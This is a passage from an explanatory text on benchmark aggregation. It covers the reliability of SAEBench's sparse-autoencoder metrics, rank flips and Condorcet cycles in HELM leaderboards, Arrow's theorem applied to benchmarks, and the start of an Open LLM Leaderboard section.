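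Nobody has a list of the concepts Gemma uses, and a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that an SAE has found them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly, using just one latent for each, and still explain nothing. They therefore built a benchmark with eight metrics and ran it on over 200 SAEs of seven designs. By October 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had called it the field's standard benchmark.

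### What the metrics measure

Six of SAEBench's metrics, including one added after publication, are the subject of the audit:

- *Sparse probing* asks whether a handful of latents is enough to recognise a concept. It picks the k latents most related to, say, a profession and trains a simple classifier on them alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts, drawn from five datasets.
- *Sae-probes* is the later addition. It does the same job with 113 datasets and tunes each classifier more carefully.
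- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so it learns gender along with profession. The metric sets the latents most related to gender to zero and tests the classifier on balanced data. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained without the bias reaches 90%, the score is 15/30 = 0.5.
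- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains one classifier per profession, then zeroes the latents most important for one of them. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the others'.
- *Automated interpretation* has a language model describe a latent after reading passages that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.
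- *RAVEL* edits facts. It copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the cause score) while still believing that Parisians speak French (the isolation score). The overall disentanglement score is the average of the two.

The remaining three metrics measure reconstruction, the removal of dangerous biology knowledge, and *absorption*. Absorption happens when a general latent, such as "starts with S", fails to activate on some words because a more specific latent activates instead.

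### Eight metrics and a tally

SAEBench has no overall score. Karvonen and colleagues plot each metric separately against L0 and write that the metrics "cannot be meaningfully combined into a single score". Users have different priorities, the metrics have different scales and noise levels, and any weights would be arbitrary. They advise developers to train new SAEs at several sparsity levels and compare whole curves. This provides some replication, since a design that leads at six levels has led with six separately trained SAEs.

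But their headline comparison is still an aggregate. They report that Matryoshka SAEs do best on five of the eight metrics in the usual sparsity range: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Counting wins is also a form of weighting, because it treats every metric equally. The benchmark's website, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues' *SAEBench* (2024), updated in 2025, describes Matryoshka as only "near best" on sparse probing, which would reduce the count to four outright wins.

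SCR and TPP are also closely related. Both adapt the same earlier method, use the same two collections of text, and work by zeroing latents. But TPP generally favours SAEs with many active latents, while SCR usually peaks at an L0 between 20 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues call this confusing. It could mean that the two metrics capture different properties, or that at least one of them doesn't work.

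### Running the same test twice

Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, examined the six metrics with three tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. The simplest test ran each metric five times on one published SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Since the SAE stayed the same, any variation in its scores was noise.

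| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Relative variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
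| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

Relative variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The last column is the smallest difference between two SAEs' scores, with one run each, that is significant at the 5% level. If each score has standard deviation s, the difference between two scores has standard deviation s√2. Because Chanin estimated s from only five runs, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78, so the threshold is 2.78 × √2 × s, or 3.93s. Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. The audit puts it at about 1.6s for three runs and 1.0s for five, but its own formula gives about 2.3s and 1.5s.

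The percentages overstate how noisy TPP is. At 50 latents its standard deviation is about the same as SCR's at 500, and its relative variation is nearly four times as high only because its average score is so close to zero. The reliability of a ranking depends on how the noise compares with the gaps between candidates. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka and similar designs lead by 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption, so noise of a few per cent cannot explain the lead on SCR. Noise could more easily change the ranking of small refinements of a single design.

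Averaging noisy scores can also produce a precise one. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.001, making it one of the most precise scores in the benchmark. Discarding noisy metrics would have removed both of its components. The formula for the variance of an average implies that the two errors have a correlation of about −0.99, probably because both scores depend on the same choice of latents. Copying more latents changes the target fact more often but also disturbs other facts, so the cause score rises by about as much as the isolation score falls.

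These thresholds only apply to comparisons between two particular SAEs. Researchers usually want to know whether one training method is better than another, and training the same design twice gives two different SAEs. Running a metric five times on one SAE misses that variation, just as Hurlbert's eight bags of leaves at a single spot missed the variation across the lake. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained five SAEs per configuration. In one configuration, the overall RAVEL score had a standard deviation of 0.009 between training runs, compared with 0.001 between re-runs in Chanin's test. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different SAEs, but with that much variation the smallest reliable difference would be about 0.035 instead of 0.004.

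### Telling similar autoencoders apart

For the second test, Chanin trained two groups of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. One group had four clearly different SAEs: a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka design, each trained with 50 and with 100 active latents. The other had four variants of one Matryoshka design, which differed only in how many nested groups of latents each training step used. Chanin trained every variant with three different seeds, so the variation in each metric's scores could be split into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and fluctuations during a training run.

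In the Matryoshka group, differences between variants made up more than 20% of the total variation for only seven of 34 scores. Simulations with pure noise produced a share that large less than once in a thousand trials. Twelve scores had shares between 10% and 20%, which is weak evidence of real differences, and the remaining fifteen showed no detectable signal.

Both numbers in "seven of 34" count some metrics more than once. The 34 scores include SCR and TPP at seven settings each, and five scores each for sparse probing and sae-probes. Of the seven that passed, four belong to the benchmark's group of basic reconstruction statistics, and they put the four variants in the same order for every seed. Two of them, mean squared error and explained variance, must always give the same ranking on the same data, since explained variance is one minus the error divided by a constant. The other three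 are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and the overall RAVEL score. That leaves three distinct metrics with a clear signal, namely reconstruction, sae-probes and RAVEL. The variant with one nested group always scores best on the reconstruction statistics, but the variant with two always scores best on sae-probes with five latents.

For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR at ten latents and sparse probing with one, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner. A researcher who trained each variant once could have reported any of three winners. Chanin acknowledges that this count is less damning than it sounds. If each seed's winner were chosen at random from the four variants, all three would differ with probability (4 × 3 × 2)/4³ = 37.5%, or on about 13 of the 34 scores. The nine cases therefore illustrate the weak signal but aren't additional evidence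 for it.

Some scores also fell as training continued. In the group of four different SAEs, TPP at 50 or more latents fell for all four, and SCR at ten latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin assumes that training improves an SAE, and so treats this as a clear failure of the metrics. But training may not improve every property. Karvonen and colleagues note on their website that absorption gets worse with longer training, so a falling score could reflect a real decline in quality. Testing which explanation is right requires SAEs whose quality is known.

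### Comparing scores with known features

Chanin's third test uses artificial activations for which the correct answer is known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates them from 16,384 invented features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. For each activation, a program selects which features are present, gives each a strength, and adds their directions together. Some features tend to occur together, and many belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can appear only if its more general parent does.

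Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data and measured their true quality in two ways. One measure matches the SAE's latents to the real features and averages how closely their directions agree. The other checks whether each latent is active exactly when its feature is present. In the audit, a metric is valid if it tracks either measure. The table shows Spearman correlations with the first measure, at a small, medium and large number of latents.

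| Metric (number of latents) | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, mixed tasks (1, 4, 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does well, but nearly every SAE scores above 0.99 on its easier tasks with 16 latents, so those tasks can't separate the best SAEs. TPP at ten latents has no relation to the first quality measure and a correlation of −0.69 with the second. At 500 latents, SCR tends to rank better SAEs lower.

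Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP. The case against SCR is strongest when it uses many latents, but Karvonen and colleagues based their main results on 20 latents and had already warned that the usual patterns break down at 500. With ten latents, SCR's correlation with quality is 0.65, which is higher than sparse probing's with one. But SCR with ten latents also ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and its correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly features appeared. Each correlation in that range comes from only five trained SAEs, and correlations between unrelated rankings of five candidates have a standard deviation of 0.5.

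One reason to keep metrics of this kind is that they can detect flaws that more repeatable metrics miss. In an appendix, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working SAE so that each latent pointed in the wrong direction. The damaged SAE scored practically the same as the original on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation, because these metrics depend only on when latents are active. But SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. If a benchmark used only the most repeatable metrics, they could therefore all miss the same flaw, much like LATEC's three complexity metrics. Of the six metrics, only RAVEL both detects the damage and clearly distinguishes similar SAEs.

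### When low correlation is noise

Chanin also measured how similarly the metrics rank the SAEs, after removing metrics whose signal was weaker than their own fluctuations. The average Spearman correlation between two metrics was 0.44 among the four clearly different SAEs and 0.08 among the four Matryoshka variants. Sparse probing with one latent had a correlation of −0.4 with sparse probing with ten.

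The first group suggests that the metrics overlap moderately, while the second suggests that nearly every metric adds something new. Noise alone could produce this difference. If two metrics measure exactly the same quality and have no shared error, the earlier formula for their correlation across candidates reduces to T/(T + N), where T is the variance of true quality and N is the variance of the noise. With T = 4 and N = 5, the correlation is 0.44. If the candidates are more alike, so that T is only 0.4, the correlation falls to 0.07, even though the metrics are just as redundant.

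The figures are too rough to confirm this explanation. Each correlation compares rankings of only four SAEs, and the correlation between two random rankings of four candidates has a standard deviation of 0.58. With 30 metrics in one group and 17 in the other, the averages cover hundreds of pairs, but all of them describe the same few SAEs. This is pseudo-replication again, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

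A better check is whether a metric ranks SAEs consistently across training seeds. Chanin tested this with the three seeds in the Matryoshka group. The average correlation between seeds was 1.00 for mean squared error, 0.67 for sae-probes with one or five latents, −0.20 for SCR at ten latents and −0.33 for sparse probing with one latent. With so few SAEs, the two negative values are indistinguishable from chance. When a metric's ranking isn't reproducible, its disagreement with other metrics is no evidence that it adds new information. The disagreement between mean squared error and sae-probes is more likely to be real, since both are fairly consistent.

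Benchmark designers can therefore avoid mistaking noise for new information by measuring each metric's repeatability before they remove the highly correlated ones. The study by Saifullah and colleagues illustrated this risk.

### How a bad metric spoils an average

Suppose SAE A is better than SAE B. On a good metric, A leads by 1 point on average, and the noise in that lead has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is normally distributed, A ranks first 84% of the time. The table shows what happens when this metric is averaged with a second one whose noise is independent.

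| Second metric | A's average lead on it | Noise on it | A's lead after averaging | Noise after averaging | A ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Equally good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 92% |
| Valid but noisy | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.58 | 74% |
| Unrelated to quality | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 76% |
| Wrong direction | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 64% |

Adding a valid metric can make the ranking worse if the metric is noisy enough. If the first metric's noise has standard deviation 1 and the second's has standard deviation s, the noise in their average has standard deviation √(1 + s²)/2, which is lower than the first metric's only if s is below √3, about 1.73. The noisy metric in the table would still be useful with less weight. Weighting each metric by one over its noise variance, here nine to one, puts A first 85% of the time.

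Running the metrics more times also reduces noise, but it can't correct a metric that favours the worse autoencoder. If the second metric favoured B by more than 1 point, the average would favour B too, and extra runs would only make the wrong order more certain. SCR at 500 latents could have this effect because its correlation with true quality is −0.64.

Common ways of putting metrics on one scale don't solve the problem. Rescaling each metric to the same spread gives full weight to a metric whose spread is mostly noise. Averaging ranks has a similar effect, because a meaningless gap of 0.001 between neighbouring scores counts as a whole rank.

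### Is Matryoshka still ahead?

Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka wins on three of six metrics instead of five of eight, although the website's description gives it only two wins and a near miss. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that absorption and a disentanglement score that passed the audit still favour Matryoshka. But Chanin didn't test absorption or the removal of dangerous knowledge, and the synthetic test couldn't include RAVEL or automated interpretation because invented features have no meaning in ordinary language. So RAVEL's score is known to be repeatable, but nobody has compared it with true features.

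The audit also tested separation on only one language model, and the SAEs in the Matryoshka group were trained for a relatively short time and may still have been improving when training stopped. The synthetic data represents every concept as a linear direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real models may contain structure nobody has thought to simulate, and that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features or their correlations.

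The synthetic data reproduces several patterns seen in real models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs recover the known features best despite poor reconstruction, which supports SAEBench's assessment of them. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite the match with SAEBench as evidence that their data is realistic, so using the same data to validate SAEBench is partly circular. The data also has built-in hierarchies, which Matryoshka SAEs are designed to capture.

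## HELM: how adding a model changes the order of the others

SAEBench deliberately omits a single overall score. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a family of benchmarks from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), includes one and uses a rule that avoids adding up scores in different units. But under that rule, the order of two language models can depend on which other models are in the table.

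The first HELM, released in November 2022, measured fairness, robustness, bias and toxicity as well as accuracy. A lighter leaderboard released a year later covered only general capabilities, such as translation and medical exam questions. Each of its tests has one accuracy score, so the tests act as the metrics. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) considered averaging these scores but called it "dubious semantically" because the tests define accuracy differently, so they ranked the models by mean win rate instead. They acknowledged that a win rate can't be interpreted in isolation, since it depends on the full set of models.

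According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the project entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. At least one later leaderboard, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), reports mean scores. But rank-based rules are still common, and HELM's public data include some of the clearest examples of how they fail. The example models date from 2023 and 2024, but the arithmetic is the same for newer ones.

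### What decides a contest between two models

Mean win rate ranks models in the same order as the Borda count, which gives a model one point for every model it beats on each metric. On a single metric, the gap between models A and B is one point plus one for every model ranked between them. Adding a model C changes that gap only if C ranks between A and B, in which case the higher of the two gains a point on the other. C can therefore change which of the two finishes higher overall, even though each metric still ranks A and B in the same order.

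*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) illustrates this by adding a fourth model to a set of three scored on nine tests.

| Tests | Order of three models | Order of four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

With three models, model 1 wins twice on each of tests 1 to 4 and once on each of tests 8 and 9, for a total of 10 wins. Model 2 also has 10, from one win on each of tests 1 to 4 and two on each of tests 5 to 7. Model 3 has 7, so models 1 and 2 tie for first place.

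Adding model 4 doesn't change the order of the other three on any test. But model 2 beats model 4 on all nine tests, while model 1 beats it on only six. Model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has 16, so model 2 is alone in first place. Zhang and Hardt divide these wins by 36. Their paper prints 17/36 for model 1, where the count gives 16/36, but model 2 leads with either figure.

Model 4 ranks immediately below model 2 on every test, as a slightly weaker version of the same model might. Each further version like it would add three wins to model 2's lead over model 1, even though model 1 beats model 2 on six of the nine tests. A developer who releases a model in several sizes could benefit from this without intending to.

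A developer could also exploit this effect deliberately by adding weaker versions of its own model. This takes less planning than some other ways of gaming a leaderboard. For example, Gordienko and colleagues proved in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that planning which tests to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so there is probably no fast method that always works.

### A flip in HELM's data

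The same thing happens with real scores. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a leaderboard based on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. CRFM ran the models itself because developers' published scores weren't comparable. Google's Gemini Ultra, for example, scored 90.0% with one prompting method and 83.7% with another.

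In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues used these data to rank models by several metrics within each subject. In one example, High School World History, they took the 15 most accurate models and averaged each one's ranks on accuracy, response time and answer length, with shorter times and answers ranking higher. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. Qwen1.5 rose to third and GPT-3.5 to fourth, while Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth.

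Llama 2 was slower than GPT-3.5 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, so adding it moved Claude down one place on response time and left GPT-3.5 where it was. This worsens Claude's average rank over three metrics by a third of a place. Llama 2 was less accurate than both, so their accuracy ranks didn't change. Someone choosing between Claude and GPT-3.5 would get a different recommendation because of a model they would probably never consider.

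Gordienko and colleagues found such flips in 44 of the 57 subjects. A subject counts if at least one of the 105 pairs formed by the 15 models flipped, so most pairs could still be stable. Still, the result means that a leaderboard's order is likely to change somewhere as new models arrive.

### A cycle in HELM's data

Pairwise majority avoids these flips, because it compares A and B using only their own results. But it can fail to produce a ranking. In Zhang and Hardt's first three-model table, model 1 beats model 2 by six tests to three, model 2 beats model 3 by seven to two, and model 3 beats model 1 by five to four. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785.

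Gordienko and colleagues found one in HELM's Formal Logic results. For accuracy, higher is better. For time and length, lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each of these wins is by two metrics to one, so any ranking of the three models contradicts at least one majority. Mean rank leaves them tied, each with an average rank of 2.

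The table also shows that the cycle depends on including length as a metric. The answer to an MMLU question is a single letter, which takes up one byte. GPT-3.5's advantage over GPT-4 on length is 0.17 bytes, which few users would care about, but it counts as much as GPT-4's 25-point lead in accuracy.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. The 22 models form 1,540 groups of three, and they tried every set of three metrics from a list of six, so there were many chances for a cycle to appear. Cycles are rare in any given group of three models. In a separate test of 35 such groups, with a slightly different list of metrics, only 1.7% of the results were cyclic. Longer rankings are more vulnerable because a single cyclic group of three makes the whole ranking inconsistent.

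### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

Flips and cycles are connected. In 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that with at least three candidates, no rule based only on rankings can meet all five conditions in the table below. The table explains what each one means for benchmarks and shows which ones the two rules discussed so far meet.

| Condition | Meaning for a benchmark | Mean win rate | Pairwise majority |
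|---|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule accepts any combination of rankings that the metrics could produce | Yes | Yes |
| Social ordering | The result is always a complete ranking without cycles | Yes | No |
| Weak Pareto | If every metric ranks A above B, so does the final ranking | Yes | Yes |
| Non-dictatorship | No single metric decides every comparison regardless of the others | Yes | Yes |
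| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The final order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders A and B | No | Yes |

Zhang and Hardt include a proof for benchmarks. It starts with a group of metrics that is *decisive*, meaning that whenever all of them rank one model above another, the final ranking does too. The full set of metrics is decisive because of the Pareto condition. The proof then shows that any decisive group of two or more metrics contains a smaller decisive group. To see why, split the group into two parts and suppose that the metrics rank three models as follows:

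- The metrics in part one rank them A, B, C.
- The metrics in part two rank them C, A, B.
- All the other metrics rank them B, C, A.

Both parts rank A above B, so the final ranking must too. If C finishes below A, the final ranking matches part one on A and C, even though every other metric ranks them the other way. Otherwise, C finishes above B, and the final ranking matches part two on C and B, again with every other metric opposed. In either case, one part alone decides the order of a pair. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, that part would decide the pair the same way wherever the metrics ranked the third model.

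The remaining step shows that a group that can put A above B against all the other metrics can also decide every other pair. Suppose the group ranks the models in the order A, B, C, and the other metrics all rank B above both A and C. The group puts A above B and the Pareto condition puts B above C, so A finishes above C. The other metrics could have ranked A and C either way, so the group also decides that pair. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs. The smaller group is therefore decisive, and the splitting can continue until only one metric is left, which is a dictator.

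The three rankings in this proof have the same rotating pattern as the rankings by accuracy, time and length in the Formal Logic example. Arrow's theorem includes universal domain as a condition because it relies on such patterns being possible.

### What the theorem leaves out

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use the scores themselves. Adding a model can't change the order of two others under a plain mean score, because each model's mean depends only on its own results. (It can if the benchmark first rescales the scores using the best and worst models in the table.)

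But a mean score requires comparable units. Subtracting seconds and bytes from accuracy in the Formal Logic results would give GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 −1.01 each and Qwen1.5 −1.83. Length largely determines these scores because its values span a full byte, while accuracy spans 0.25 and time 0.17 seconds. If time were in milliseconds, it would determine the order and Qwen1.5 would win. Zhang and Hardt compare this dominance by one metric to a dictatorship. They add that even metrics with similar scales can differ in how hard it is to gain a point, so a mean score rewards progress on the easier ones.

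They also measured how much rankings change in practice across 18 benchmarks. Seven of these average their scores and eleven use win rates. The eleven include three from HELM and seven from HEIM, a related project that tests image generators. For each benchmark, they calculated two quantities, *diversity* and *sensitivity*.

Diversity measures how much the tests disagree about the order of the models. Add up each model's ranks over all n tests. If the tests agree, some totals will be much larger than others, and if the tests are unrelated, the totals will be fairly similar. With m models, and S as the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total,

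diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m)).

If there are no ties, this is the same as

diversity = (1 − 1/n)(1 − r),

where r is the average Spearman correlation between pairs of tests. So diversity is 0 when all the tests rank the models identically. For GLUE, a set of nine language tests, it was 0.16, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.82. For six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard it was 0.82, which corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.02. However, Zhang and Hardt used just the top 100 models from that leaderboard, and correlations tend to be lower among candidates of similar quality, as in the SAEBench audit.

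Sensitivity measures how far the final ranking can move after a change that leaves the order on each test intact. For win-rate benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt ranked only the top fifth of the models, then searched for the set of weaker models that would change that ranking most when added. On more than half of these benchmarks, at least one model could move by half the length of the list or more. On one HEIM benchmark of image aesthetics, where the top fifth was only about five models, 40% of the pairs (about four of ten) could swap places. These are worst cases, and adding models for ordinary reasons will usually change a leaderboard less.

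For benchmarks that average scores, the study replaced some of the correct answers in each test with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that test without, in principle, changing their order, which has the same effect as giving the test less weight. By default, a test could lose up to 99% of its correct answers, and it is hard to call such a large change in weight irrelevant. A milder version is more convincing because every test kept at least half its correct answers, so no weight could be more than twice another. Even then, 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could swap and one model could move by 45% of the list.

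### Why stability is easy to get

Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. When they measured sensitivity as the share of swapped pairs, its correlation with diversity was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. The 0.61 figure is less reliable because HELM and HEIM had missing scores, which they had to estimate when calculating diversity.

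Part of this relationship follows from arithmetic. If every test ranks A above B, adding a model C can't reverse them, because no test can give the order B, C, A. Changing the weights can't reverse them either. The more the tests agree, the fewer pairs can swap. The arithmetic doesn't determine how steep the trade-off is, so experiments were still needed to measure it. Most real benchmarks fell roughly along a line between two artificial ones. One was a single test copied 100 times, which had no diversity and perfect stability, and the other was a set of random scores.

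As the copied test shows, a stable ranking isn't necessarily a good one, because duplicating a metric, even inexactly, can make a benchmark more stable. Zhang and Hardt also checked how well a few tests could reproduce each benchmark's full ranking. Low-diversity benchmarks generally needed fewer, and Zhang and Hardt suggest that these benchmarks contain more redundant tests.

### Three patterns that prevent cycles

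Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic. Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must handle every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics may never produce the combinations that cause trouble. The paper examines three patterns under which pairwise majority always gives a proper ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions. The first two require an odd number of metrics.

**Single-peaked rankings.** It is possible to arrange the models along a line so that each metric has a favourite position, with models ranking lower the further they are from it in either direction. Model size might provide such a line, if speed favours the smallest models and accuracy peaks at a medium or large size. An example from HELM is the subject Human Aging:

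| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (November) | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-4 (November) |
| Length | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (November) |

June and November refer to two versions of GPT-4 from 2023. Each metric ranks a different model first, but the rankings are single-peaked when the models are ordered November, June, GPT-3.5. Pairwise majority ranks the June version first, GPT-3.5 second and the November version third.

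This works because the metrics' favourites can also be sorted along the line, and the June version is the middle favourite. Against any model to its left, it wins on the metric that ranks it first and on every metric whose favourite is further right, which together make a majority. The same holds in reverse for models to its right. With only three models, a quick test for single-peaked rankings is whether at least one model never comes last. The June version never comes last, but in Formal Logic each model comes last once, so those rankings fail the test.

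Rankings are **group-separable** if every set of three or more models can be divided into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is better. Human Aging also has this pattern, because each metric ranks the November version either above both other models or below both. A more common case might be a few models that are slower and less accurate than the rest, so every metric ranks them at the bottom. Cycles can't occur because a majority of metrics ranks one whole group above the other, and the same is true when each group is divided further.

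**Near-consensus** means that any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently. Gordienko and colleagues call this "distance-restricted to degree 1". They expect it when several metrics measure the same construct, such as HELM's variants of accuracy, which all check whether an answer matches the correct one but differ in how much extra text or formatting they allow. The requirement is strict. With five models (ten pairs), Kendall's tau between any two metrics must be at least 0.8, and with 22 models it must be above 0.99.

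Gordienko and colleagues tested how often pairwise majority voting is transitive, meaning that its results contain no cycles. They used four accuracy variants and two efficiency metrics, time and length. They tested every set of three to six of these metrics on 83 sets of models and all 57 subjects, which produced 198,702 *profiles*. Each profile contains the rankings that one set of metrics gives one set of models in one subject. Majority voting was transitive in 93.65% of the profiles, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes.

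The result depended heavily on which metrics were included. These are the figures for sets of three:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Transitive majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The patterns guarantee a transitive majority ranking, but the ranking can also be transitive without them. Gordienko and colleagues also examined six conventional classification methods on 63 datasets, using accuracy and two measures of robustness. Only 17 datasets had one of the three patterns, but 51 had a transitive majority ranking. They recommend checking for the patterns first, then testing the majority ranking directly, and using a shortlist if that ranking contains a cycle.

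### Consistency through near-copies

In the middle row of the table, majority voting almost always produced a ranking, even though the metrics covered both accuracy and efficiency. This is because two of the three metrics are near-identical measures of accuracy. Together they form a majority, so they decide almost every comparison, and the ranking is almost entirely by accuracy. The efficiency metric matters only where the two accuracy metrics differ.

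The Formal Logic cycle shows this more clearly. Suppose the benchmark includes three copies of one metric and one copy of each of the other two. GPT-3.5 used to beat GPT-4 on time and length, but with three copies of accuracy it loses three to two. The cycle disappears whether the copied metric is accuracy, time or length.

| Metric with three copies | Majority ranking |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 |
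| Time | Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Length | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 |

All three rankings are free of cycles, but each has a different winner because each repeats the order given by the copied metric. The absence of cycles therefore can't show which ranking is right, or whether the benchmark should have a ranking at all.

In the study by Gordienko and colleagues, the accuracy variants had this kind of majority over the efficiency metrics in 32 of the 42 sets of metrics, and the efficiency metrics had one in only four. With all six metrics, accuracy has four votes and efficiency has two, so a model that is slightly more accurate on every variant beats one that is much faster and more concise. This imbalance partly explains the overall figure of 93.65%.

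Without the copies, the advantage over random rankings seems to disappear. In the four sets of one accuracy and two efficiency metrics, 80.84% of profiles were transitive. Three random rankings are transitive 94.4% of the time with three models, 83.0% with four and 67.6% with five. Nearly all the sets of models in the study had three to five members, and averaging over their actual sizes gives 80% to 83% for random rankings. Single-peakedness was slightly less common than in random rankings, at 39.8% compared with 46.1%.

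The study's largest group, of nine models, fits this explanation. Exactly 80% of its three-metric profiles were transitive, which is also the share of three-metric sets in which accuracy variants have a majority (16 of 20). Since those 16 sets almost never produce cycles, the other four must have produced them in most cases, if not nearly all. Most leaderboards have far more than nine models.

A consistent ranking can also arise without outvoting. Gordienko and colleagues looked separately at profiles in which accuracy, time and length each had a different winner. About a third of these (256 of 760) still had one of the three patterns. One of them is Human Aging, where the majority ranking is a real compromise because the June version of GPT-4 beats each rival on two of the three metrics and no metric is a copy of another.

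Repeating a metric can also be legitimate. Gordienko and colleagues suggest it as a way to give an important metric more weight, and it preserves the single-peaked and group-separable patterns. If a hospital decides that accuracy matters three times as much as speed, it can reasonably count accuracy three times and speed once. Repetition becomes a problem when a metric's weight depends on how many variants of it a software package happens to report.

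A ranking without cycles may still change if the response times or exam questions change. Gordienko and colleagues took the profiles with a transitive ranking on accuracy, time and length, and tested how small changes in response times would affect the order. Changes of up to 5% could alter it in 19% of cases, and changes of up to 10% in 33%. When they resampled the exam questions and recalculated all three metrics, the full order stayed the same in about 76% of samples and the winner in 87%.

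HELM Lite omits the original HELM's robustness and fairness metrics, partly because they were well correlated with accuracy. In a majority vote, accuracy, robustness and fairness would together have outvoted bias and toxicity whenever the three agreed. Liang and colleagues note that the correlation holds at least for the simple versions of robustness and fairness they had defined, and they measured it on the models in the original HELM. If a later model became more accurate without becoming fairer, a leaderboard without the fairness metric wouldn't show that.

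## The Open LLM Leaderboard: six benchmarks, about two independent signals

Measuring how much the metrics in a set overlap requires scores for many models, and safety benchmarks usually cover too few. The Open LLM Leaderboard has complete scores for 4,576 language models on six benchmarks of general capability. The same calculations work for safety metrics such as refusal rates or privacy leaks.

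The leaderboard no longer runs. Hugging Face, which hosted it, lists it among its archived projects, and a March 14, 2025 post by burtenshaw on the company's site called it "completed, retired, dead". According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), benchmark datasets on the site can now host their own leaderboards. The models in the old table are out of date, but the table is still useful for studying aggregation.

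The six benchmarks are:

- *IFEval*, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit
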